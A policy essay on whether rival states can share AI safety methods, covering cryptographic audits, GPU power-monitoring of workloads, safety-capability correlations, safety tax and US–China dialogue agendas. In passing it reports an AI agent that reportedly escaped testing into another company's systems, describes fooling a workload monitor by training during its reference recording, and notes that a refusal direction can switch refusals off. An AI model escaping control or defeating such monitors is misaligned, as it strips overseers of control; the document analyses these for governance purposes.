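Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a chipmaker. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer first publishes a commitment, a digital seal that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test text. The developer runs the model on it and returns the score with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that score. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust them to suit the test. But the developer sees the test text, so the auditor can't safely reuse it on a later model.

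Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could check each proof in under half a second. They calculated these times by testing the model's main operations separately on made-up numbers and adding up the results. At 50 seconds each, proofs for a thousand questions of that length would take about 14 hours for a small model.

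This proves how well a model performs, but not how the developer trained it. Training is much harder to prove because it is long, often involves randomness and takes far more computation than using the finished model, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over three months.

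Such a proof can hide the training data, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that it does not hide the training process, because anyone checking the proof has to know which procedure it covers. That procedure is often a trade secret, and in safety work it may be what the developer was afraid to explain. A narrower claim may be easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a design that would let a developer adjusting an existing model prove that it used only permitted data, without showing the data or which examples it picked.

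Another proposal is to repeat the computation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data centre that both sides trust re-runs work that a developer has declared and reports only whether the results match. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a match is enough only if it would be infeasible to produce a matching declaration without doing the work. The data centre would also hold some of a country's most sensitive information, so both governments would have to be sure that none of it leaks.

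### Checking a chip's work from its power supply

An inspector may be able to tell what a chip is doing from its power use, without seeing the computation. Training and ordinary use draw electricity in different patterns, partly because training regularly pauses to update the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. It was less reliable against some attempts to disguise training.

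In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the work that an operator had declared, then looked for anything that departed from it, so the inspector needs no examples of forbidden training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. These results come from one GPU running a very small model. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 such chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

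The reference recording has the same initialization problem. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor sounded an alarm during nearly all idle periods, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

The sensor's readings can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models, so an operator would have reason to object to the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp's method worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 readings. A slower sensor might therefore distinguish training from other work while picking up fewer secrets, though they did not test how much it would still reveal.

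### A result without instructions

A developer whose model fails a test inside an enclave learns that the model gives dangerous answers, but not how to train it to stop. The tester may know a remedy, but the enclave releases only the result. Similarly, a state could watch a rival prove that all its warheads match without learning how to make its own warheads less likely to explode in a fire. The sharer reveals little because it does not explain how anything works, but a recipient with unsafe weapons or models needs that explanation.

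A bare requirement can guide engineers if they can read it, as carmakers can with the rules on automatic braking. Secret test questions don't give a developer that guidance, but they have to stay secret because a developer that could practise on them could also train its model to pass them and nothing else. The tester can still publish the kinds of danger it looks for, as Trask and colleagues did. That tells a developer what to work on, but one that doesn't know how to fix the problem still needs someone to explain a method.

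## Measurements: how far AI safety techniques also raise capability

Explaining a safety method to a rival developer may make its models more capable as well as safer. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and tests of hacking ability, RAND points to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which can suggest better ways to build them. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, add that a system that does what its developer intended is more useful almost by definition. They worry that some safety work therefore advances capabilities more than safeguards.

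This is a reason for secrecy only if the technique raises capability and the rival would not soon have found it anyway. Researchers have measured how much several techniques raise or lower capability, but there is much less evidence on how soon a rival would have found them.

### What a correlation across models measures

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between safety and capability across dozens of models that are now long outdated. They suspected that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, because more capable models also score higher on many safety tests.

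Their main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to the same average and spread so that no benchmark would dominate. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, which they used as each model's capability score, captured about 71 per cent of the variation, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

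Next they compared the capability score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues give theirs as percentages, and a higher safety score always means a safer model:

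| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizes everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
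| Resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past its refusals) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

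These correlations don't show that half of all safety techniques raise capability. The 82 per cent correlation for ETHICS shows that more capable models recognize moral norms better, probably because they know more about everything, but not that teaching a model moral norms would make it better at mathematics. A low correlation doesn't rule out an effect on capability either, since training models to resist jailbreaks could still raise or lower their other abilities.

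Ren and colleagues' own work on calibration shows how much the comparison matters. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. In the simplest case it is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

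Here c is the model's stated confidence and a is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Only the (a − c)² term measures calibration. A model that is always 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one has the better (lower) score.

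Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for calibration error alone. But a researcher comparing two calibration methods on the same model can still use the Brier score to see which works better. Ren and colleagues accept this, but would rather replace such metrics than rely on researchers to keep the model fixed, a rule that people have often ignored.

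A correlation can also disappear when researchers separate its causes. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on a general knowledge test correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47). Subtracting each model's and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. Nearly all of the original correlation came from some models and some languages having better results on both measures.

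Newer studies make the figure of "around half" look less certain. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges which were unsafe. Scores had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge under the benchmark's official scoring rule, but only 0.16 when they measured how often a model correctly recognized harmless records. The correlation for harmless records had been 0.85 on their first nine models. They also found that an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18. A quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

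*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. One popular measure of bias correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. If safety benchmarks measure different things, their average correlation with capability has no clear meaning. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

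A direct test of a safety technique compares the same model before and after training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as the model's reasoning score after safety training minus its score before. Researchers call a drop in the score a safety tax or alignment tax. A rise means the technique has a capability externality, which is a concern for anyone sharing it.

### RLHF made models more useful without making them know more

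The best-known evidence on RLHF comes from a comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to get GPT-3 to do what users asked. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

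The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the text.

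The small model was better at doing what people asked, but it almost certainly didn't know more than a model more than 100 times its size. RLHF made the models worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original training, without making people like the answers less.

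RLHF can therefore make a model more useful while lowering its test scores. The preference result matters if the worry is that sharing RLHF will improve a rival's commercial product, because customers pay for a model that does what they ask. But it doesn't show whether the model can now do harder work, which is what matters if the worry is a rival's weapons research.

Developers can also use RLHF to make a model helpful separately from using it to make the model harmless. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI gave GPT-4 one round of RLHF to make it as helpful as possible and a later round to make it harmless. A tester who used the version between the two found that it tried to satisfy any request, and it once suggested assassinating leaders in AI. Most of the commercial value presumably came from the helpfulness training. A developer could tell a rival which kinds of answer its raters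 mark as harmful, and why, without explaining how it makes its models helpful. This would help only a rival that already knew how to run RLHF, but that rival would gain little capability from it.

### Five words that quadrupled a score

The clearest measured gain comes from elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the reasoning back to the model and asked for a final answer. With a version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on harder school mathematics problems. When the model was instead shown eight solved problems without any reasoning, it reached only 33.8 per cent on the arithmetic.

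The phrase did not help on every task. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On another, it rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent, but rewording the request for a final answer raised it to 54.3 per cent without any reasoning. Some of an apparent gain in reasoning can therefore come from getting the model to answer in the expected form. The arithmetic gain remained after the same change in wording.

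Kojima and colleagues were studying capability, not safety, but their result also matters for safety testing. In 2022, a safety tester who asked the arithmetic questions without the short instruction would have reported that the model could answer fewer than one in five, when it could answer nearly four in five. The measured gains are out of date because developers now train models to reason at length without being told to, but testers may find other short instructions that help newer models as much.

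### What new architectures owed to interpretability

RAND says, without naming examples, that discoveries in interpretability have "in a few cases" inspired more efficient architectures (the basic designs of AI models). Models with these architectures are no safer, but they would suit developers who are short of advanced chips, as many in China are.

One design that fits the description is H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues presented in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). Most language models are transformers, which compare each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with roughly the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry forward a running summary, which takes less computation for long texts, but in 2022 they were worse at language. Interpretability researchers had noticed that some parts of a transformer find the last place the current word appeared and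 predict that the word that came next will do so again. Fu, Dao and colleagues turned this into a small test and added another from older research on memory in neural networks. Existing state space models did poorly on both, so the team designed a layer that could do what the tests required.

Interpretability helped show what the more efficient models lacked, but the models themselves came from control engineering, and the team had to invent the new layer. The engineers used the finding as a target, much as a developer could use a test of hacking ability to make a model better at hacking. One example can't show how often interpretability findings raise capability, but it does show that people other than the safety researchers can use them this way, for purposes the researchers may not have had in mind. That makes the capability gain hard to predict before sharing.

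Some interpretability findings endanger safeguards more directly than they endanger a lead in capability. Researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. A developer can use this finding to strengthen refusals, but anyone with the model's weights can use it to turn refusals off.

### Safety training that costs capability

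Many safety techniques make models worse at other things. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this in models trained to reason at length before answering. They trained separate copies of one such model, s1.1-32B, each on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In one dataset, the model thinks briefly and refuses a harmful request. In the other, SafeChain, it reasons at length before responding safely.

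| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered the model's accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it. SafeChain lowered the model's average accuracy by about seven points. That average includes a 30-question mathematics contest, on which the model got three fewer right, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

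The loss in capability also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on a test of graduate-level science, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model lost eight points on the same test, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the R1-derived model lost less because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model, so their style was already similar to its own.

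Their results show that safety training can substantially reduce a model's capability, but they tested only simple methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence does not support this, and that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Some methods aim to avoid this loss. For example, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that leaves the weights most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training.

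*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence that safety training can avoid a large loss of capability. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each method trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program tested the model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that clearly made it worse at one of them. For all ten failures, the agents found a method that passed this check and also improved the model's results on a safety test the agents had never seen.

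The check would have missed small losses, because it rejected a model only if the whole margin of error lay below the original score. It would also have missed damage to abilities such as programming. Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. Despite these gaps in the check, for three of the seven, none of their proposals both passed it and improved safety.

In terms of capability, these methods are good candidates for sharing. Chen and colleagues looked for losses in capability rather than gains, so their results do not rule out slight gains from some methods. But the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most methods trained the target model on its own answers. A rival that learned such a method would learn how to change its model's behaviour without learning how the sharer had built a better model.

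A technique that reduces capability is even safer to explain to a rival, but the rival has less reason to use it. No company wants to halve its model's score on reasoning tests, and a military laboratory may want to even less. Companies did not need to be persuaded to use RLHF, because it made models that people preferred. Recipients may therefore decline to use the techniques that give away the least, unless the loss of capability is small or a regulator makes everyone accept it.

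A technique that makes models more useful can also cause harm by leading developers to release them too soon. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for everyone else, because the developer keeps the profits and bears only part of the harm from an accident. This resembles the fear that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons ready for use.

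### How soon would others have found it?

If a rival would have discovered something later, explaining it gives the rival only a head start. In response to the objection that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Most of the idea behind RLHF was public before InstructGPT. Researchers had used human feedback to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by 2017, and to train language models to summarize text by 2020. Ouyang and colleagues say their method followed this work. Other groups were meanwhile teaching models to follow instructions by training them on large collections of existing language tasks. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models trained this way, so OpenAI had added something to what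 was public, but a competitor that read the literature already knew roughly what to try.

Other researchers also found prompts similar to "Let's think step by step". In 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure how much it helped. Kojima and colleagues later showed that such a phrase greatly improved results on some tasks. About six months after that, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reported that an automatic search had found a longer version that raised the arithmetic score from 78.7 to 82.0 per cent. The search was designed to improve on the known phrase, so it doesn't show how long a search without that hint would have taken. But several groups were trying similar wording, so a developer that had kept the phrase secret would probably not have kept its advantage for long.

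Reasoning models give some idea of how long a developer can keep a method secret. OpenAI released o1, the first large reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Huang and colleagues describe as matching o1 on benchmarks, along with a report on how it had trained the model. This was a capability technique, and DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing from o1 that the approach worked. It may also have started before o1 came out. The case suggests that withholding the method gave OpenAI a lead of months rather than years, and RAND thinks a lead of months could matter.

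These examples all involve published ideas or released products, so they don't show what effect a private explanation to a rival would have had. No experiment has compared rivals with and without such an explanation.

AI agents may now be shortening the time rediscovery takes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents' best methods overtook the best human proposals after 6.4 hours on average, although the comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also drew heavily on published research. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods built on the same earlier approach, and when Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the improvement in safety fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of what was possible. That comparison rests on a single run of each kind, but it suggests that the agents were recombining what others had shared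 more than discovering it afresh.

Automation both strengthens and weakens RAND's argument. If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months matters more, but a rival with good agents also needs less time to close it. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. At least for failures that a benchmark already measures, a rival may soon be able to find a workable remedy in days without help.

However, the agents could not start until people had chosen the failures and assembled tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that an unknown or very rare failure has no benchmark, so an agent has nothing to measure its progress against. A developer that notices a new way for models to deceive users could therefore help a rival a great deal by describing the failure and how to detect it, then letting the rival find its own remedy.

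## Expert assessments: which AI safety topics rivals can discuss

A delegation preparing for talks with a rival has to choose its topics, but nobody has measured what discussing most of them would reveal. Several groups of researchers and former officials have therefore tried to judge which AI safety topics rivals can discuss, either by reasoning or by asking experts. None of them studied an actual conversation to see what leaked.

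### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, considered four areas in which countries already cooperate on AI safety or in which prominent bodies have called for it. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safe it is. The group rated each area against four risks:

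| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims about systems and doesn't improve them | Minimal: the parties can limit checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of each side's hardware | Minimal to moderate: a rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
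| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can keep to knowledge that all sides share | Minimal: the parties can leave out sensitive areas | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states may push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, but partners might notice | Moderate: each side may have to describe its existing infrastructure | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
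| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests may include ways to improve performance, but other research matters more | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give access to a model, though probably not unnoticed |

No rating is higher than moderate, so the areas differ less than a ranking suggests. If minimal counts as 0, the middle rating as 1 and moderate as 2, the totals across the four risks are 0 for protocols, 2 for verification, 5 for evaluations and 6 for infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues don't add up their ratings, and these totals give the four risks equal weight, which a government that feared sabotage most would not do.

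Verification and protocols are rated easier for rivals to discuss because both can start from things the two sides already know. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so the country below knows in advance how much detail the pictures can show. Similarly, a country could let a rival check how much computing it used without explaining what the computing was for. Bucknall and colleagues mention formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, as an exception because it could uncover properties that the system's own developers had not known about.

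Protocols also need less contact between partners. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident without continuing to collaborate afterwards, while a shared computing centre would keep their engineers working together for years. The ratings may therefore partly reflect how closely the partners would have to work, as well as what they would discuss.

The four areas are also broad, and the risk varies widely within each. In evaluation, for example, rivals could study how a model's score rises when its training data happen to include the test questions, while giving away very little. They could also share general software for running tests without sharing any test of hacking ability. A delegation that ruled out evaluation altogether would lose these subjects too.

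Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits of the four areas. A protocol that contains only common knowledge gets the best possible ratings, but for the same reason the recipient can't learn much from it. It might still help if developers know what they should do but aren't doing it.

### An agenda for unofficial talks

The IAPS brief of May 2024 is more specific, because it was meant for people planning track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts. Its aim is to find topics whose discussion is unlikely to cause either proliferation (revealing how to build a more powerful system) or unintended capabilities disclosure (revealing how powerful a country's systems already are).

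IAPS gives several reasons why a government might want to hide its level of capability. A rival that knows it can't match a country's cyber defences may invest in a different kind of weapon. It may also act more boldly once it is sure what the other side can do. But governments sometimes reveal their strength on purpose, to reassure or deter, so IAPS counts a disclosure as unintended only if the government did not want it. Under this definition, a participant who tells a foreign colleague a secret to build trust would still be making an unintended disclosure.

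The recommended agenda has seven themes. IAPS also describes ways in which most of them could still leak:

| Theme | Recommended topics | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own rules | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and company safety frameworks | A developer has begun testing for a new danger, which suggests its models may have reached it |
| National regulation | Lessons from each country's laws, and which risks a country can handle alone | Dangers seen in unreleased models |
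| International rules | Risks that need joint action, possible institutions, and "red lines" nobody should cross | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | What researchers should publish, joint controls, and how to share AI's benefits | How developers protect their model weights |
| How disasters might happen | Routes to accidents or misuse, and what published research implies | Which dangers the speakers seem most worried about |
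| Technical safety methods | Safe interaction between AI systems, discouraging them from seeking power, and detecting unusual behaviour | Details of the systems for which the methods were designed |
| Safety evaluations | How to organize good tests, and how to test whether a model could evade human control | Techniques that also make AI agents more capable |

Unlike RAND, IAPS includes some technical subjects. It chose three safety methods that seem unlikely to make a system more useful. Detecting unusual behaviour, for instance, gives a warning when a model receives an input very different from its training data, but it doesn't make the model better at its work. Research on how AI systems interact has another advantage for rivals, because no country can prevent a bad interaction by controlling only its own systems. IAPS cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which fairly simple trading programs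 interacted badly and did damage in financial markets.

IAPS divides the abilities that evaluations test into offensive ones, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, and evasive ones, such as copying oneself to a server that the developer doesn't control. Testing an ability involves drawing it out of the model, so explaining a test of weapons knowledge could help a rival obtain a weapon. Explaining a test of evasive abilities is less risky because a rival would have less use for a model that escapes the rival's own control.

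This distinction was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent that escapes by hacking uses much the same skills as one sent to attack a rival. IAPS had already warned that tests of whether a model could copy itself might help people build better agents of any kind. Rivals could still compare how they isolate a model during a test, but a detailed method for eliciting the model's best escape attempt now looks much closer to an offensive evaluation.

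Much of the agenda is also low-risk only if participants keep to public information. IAPS admits that some discussions would be more productive if participants could mention what they had seen in unreleased models. An agenda item's title therefore isn't enough to judge its risk. "Routes to accidents" could mean a review of published papers or a description of an alarming laboratory incident from last week.

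A rival can also use shared safety technology for purposes the sharer dislikes, even if sharing it gives away no capability. IAPS points out that China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a better filter for harmful requests might also make censorship more effective. An American developer might accept this risk when sharing a filter that recognizes questions about nerve gas, but not when sharing a general method of training filters.

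### What former negotiators think is feasible

Talks on a topic that is safe to discuss may still make no progress. Shortly before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a poll by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in track II talks or AI safety, rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

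Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two countries had already reached an agreement under President Biden. The other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, the publicly available code on which many companies and governments rely. The track II group rated nearly every topic as more feasible and considered the topics more urgent.

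Four topics led when Kimmel considered feasibility and value together:

- the risk that present or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

The former officials had reasons for their pessimism. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In the official AI talks of 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. But years of failed negotiations may also lead people to expect too little, and organizers of track II talks may have the opposite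 bias.

The group is so small that if one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the average would have risen by about 0.3 points. Kimmel found the officials through his own professional contacts, who most likely had similar experience. All of them had worked for the American side, so their feasibility ratings include guesses about what China would accept.

Xiao, a Chinese expert, agrees with the poll on where to start. She considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. For failures of advanced AI systems, she suggests a joint technical group on methods of evaluation and incident reporting. She thinks the main obstacles, at least to cooperation on misuse, are political rather than technical.

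The poll covered progress and importance but not the risk of leaks, and its leading topics include some of the most sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as a moderate risk to other secrets because tests on biological weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge. Both governments have a strong interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make a weapon, but an exact explanation of how a model might help would be dangerous whoever had it. They can reduce this problem by discussing who might misuse AI and what warning signs to look for, without sharing their test questions. American and Chinese experts took a similar approach in their talks on nuclear terrorism.

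### The case for avoiding technical subjects

RAND's preference for nontechnical subjects is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how much a method would reveal, because a government can decide to explain the method later but can't take an explanation back. The subjects RAND suggests include red lines and how to run a government safety institute. Discussing them also lets experts get to know each other before a crisis without having to share anything secret.

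The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how a reporting system should work. A country can usually justify an exchange more easily at home if it also receives something.

More worryingly, RAND argues that safety help could do harm even if it taught China nothing about building more capable AI. It compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. If AI became easier to control, China might use it in more military systems before it was reliable enough, and a failure could start a crisis. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan nuclear locks. But RAND concedes that some nontechnical help could have the same effect, since better risk management may also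 make a general more willing to use AI. The argument is therefore a reason to consider what the recipient will do with any kind of help, rather than a reason to favour nontechnical subjects.

The distinction between technical and nontechnical is also a poor guide to how much some disclosures reveal. The car-braking rules revealed little even though they were technical. A conversation about company policy sounds harmless, but if a developer mentions that it has suddenly tightened security around one model, its rivals may conclude that the model is much more powerful than the last. Incident reports can be even more revealing, because the most useful ones describe what a model was able to do.

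A country with a small lead has less to lose from a leak, but its government may guard a lead of a few months more anxiously than one of several years. Xiao reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shocked people in Silicon Valley by showing how close Chinese models had come to the best American ones. RAND doesn't estimate how many days of its lead a country would lose through any particular safety discussion, and without such an estimate the argument can justify withholding almost anything.

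### The case for publishing alignment methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for nearly the opposite policy. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the post's example, the United States finds a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Keeping the method secret would leave rivals building less safe systems, and an accident with one of those could harm Americans too. Publishing it would make rivals' systems safer while preserving the US lead in capability, because the method doesn't help anyone train a larger model.

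Publishing a method, rather than explaining it privately, also lets outsiders find mistakes in it and lets companies and countries that weren't invited to the talks use it. The post adds that researchers like to publish, so a government that stopped them might lose some of them to other countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives an economic reason for sharing. A developer pays the whole cost of its safety research but receives only part of the benefit, so developers left to themselves will probably do too little of it. Knowledge also isn't used up when another developer uses it.

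The post describes its policy as giving up one second of lead to move the "doomsday clock" back ten minutes, but it gives no measurements to support that 600-to-one ratio. An example with invented numbers shows what a government would need to know. Suppose a rival's AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a new method would reduce that chance by a tenth, and there is an even chance that the rival would use it. Sharing the method then lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the sharer would give up 1,000 days of its lead to be certain of avoiding the disaster, and values each day equally, it should share only if doing so shortens its lead by less than one day. If the chance of disaster were 20 per cent, and the rival would certainly use a method that halved it, sharing would be worthwhile if it shortened the lead by less than 100 days. Someone who thinks the accident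 risk is large and the safety methods are good can therefore support publication and still accept RAND's claim that months matter.

Publishing alignment methods carries some risk, because some of them also improve capability. The post acknowledges that RLHF does both, and proposes removing the details relevant to capability from such methods. That may leave too little for a reader to use, as with the articles on the TEA laser, though a rival with good AI agents might fill the gaps more easily. Sharing interpretability tools and the results of attacks on models can also be risky, although the post describes them as mostly free of capability gains. Interpretability has helped people design more efficient models, and a list of successful attacks on a system still in use shows others how to attack it. Waiting until the developer has repaired the weaknesses would remove much of that danger.

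Publishing a method also doesn't make anyone use it, especially if it lowers a model's performance. The post proposes independent bodies with the power to require safety work, but it acknowledges that state agencies would not open up their alignment research voluntarily. The policy would therefore be easiest to carry out in countries whose legislatures and courts can force an agency to publish, and those countries can't be sure that their rivals will do the same.

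### Fitting the form of cooperation to the technique

Blomquist and colleagues take a position between these two. They think capability research can be clearly separated from some safety work, including tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans, and ways to shut a system down or limit who can use it. Other safety work is closely tied to capability. Making a model more reliable improves its performance, and methods for supervising very capable AI may advance AI in general. They propose sharing the separable work more freely. For sensitive work, a developer could disclose only selected parts or share it through an intermediary that both sides trust.

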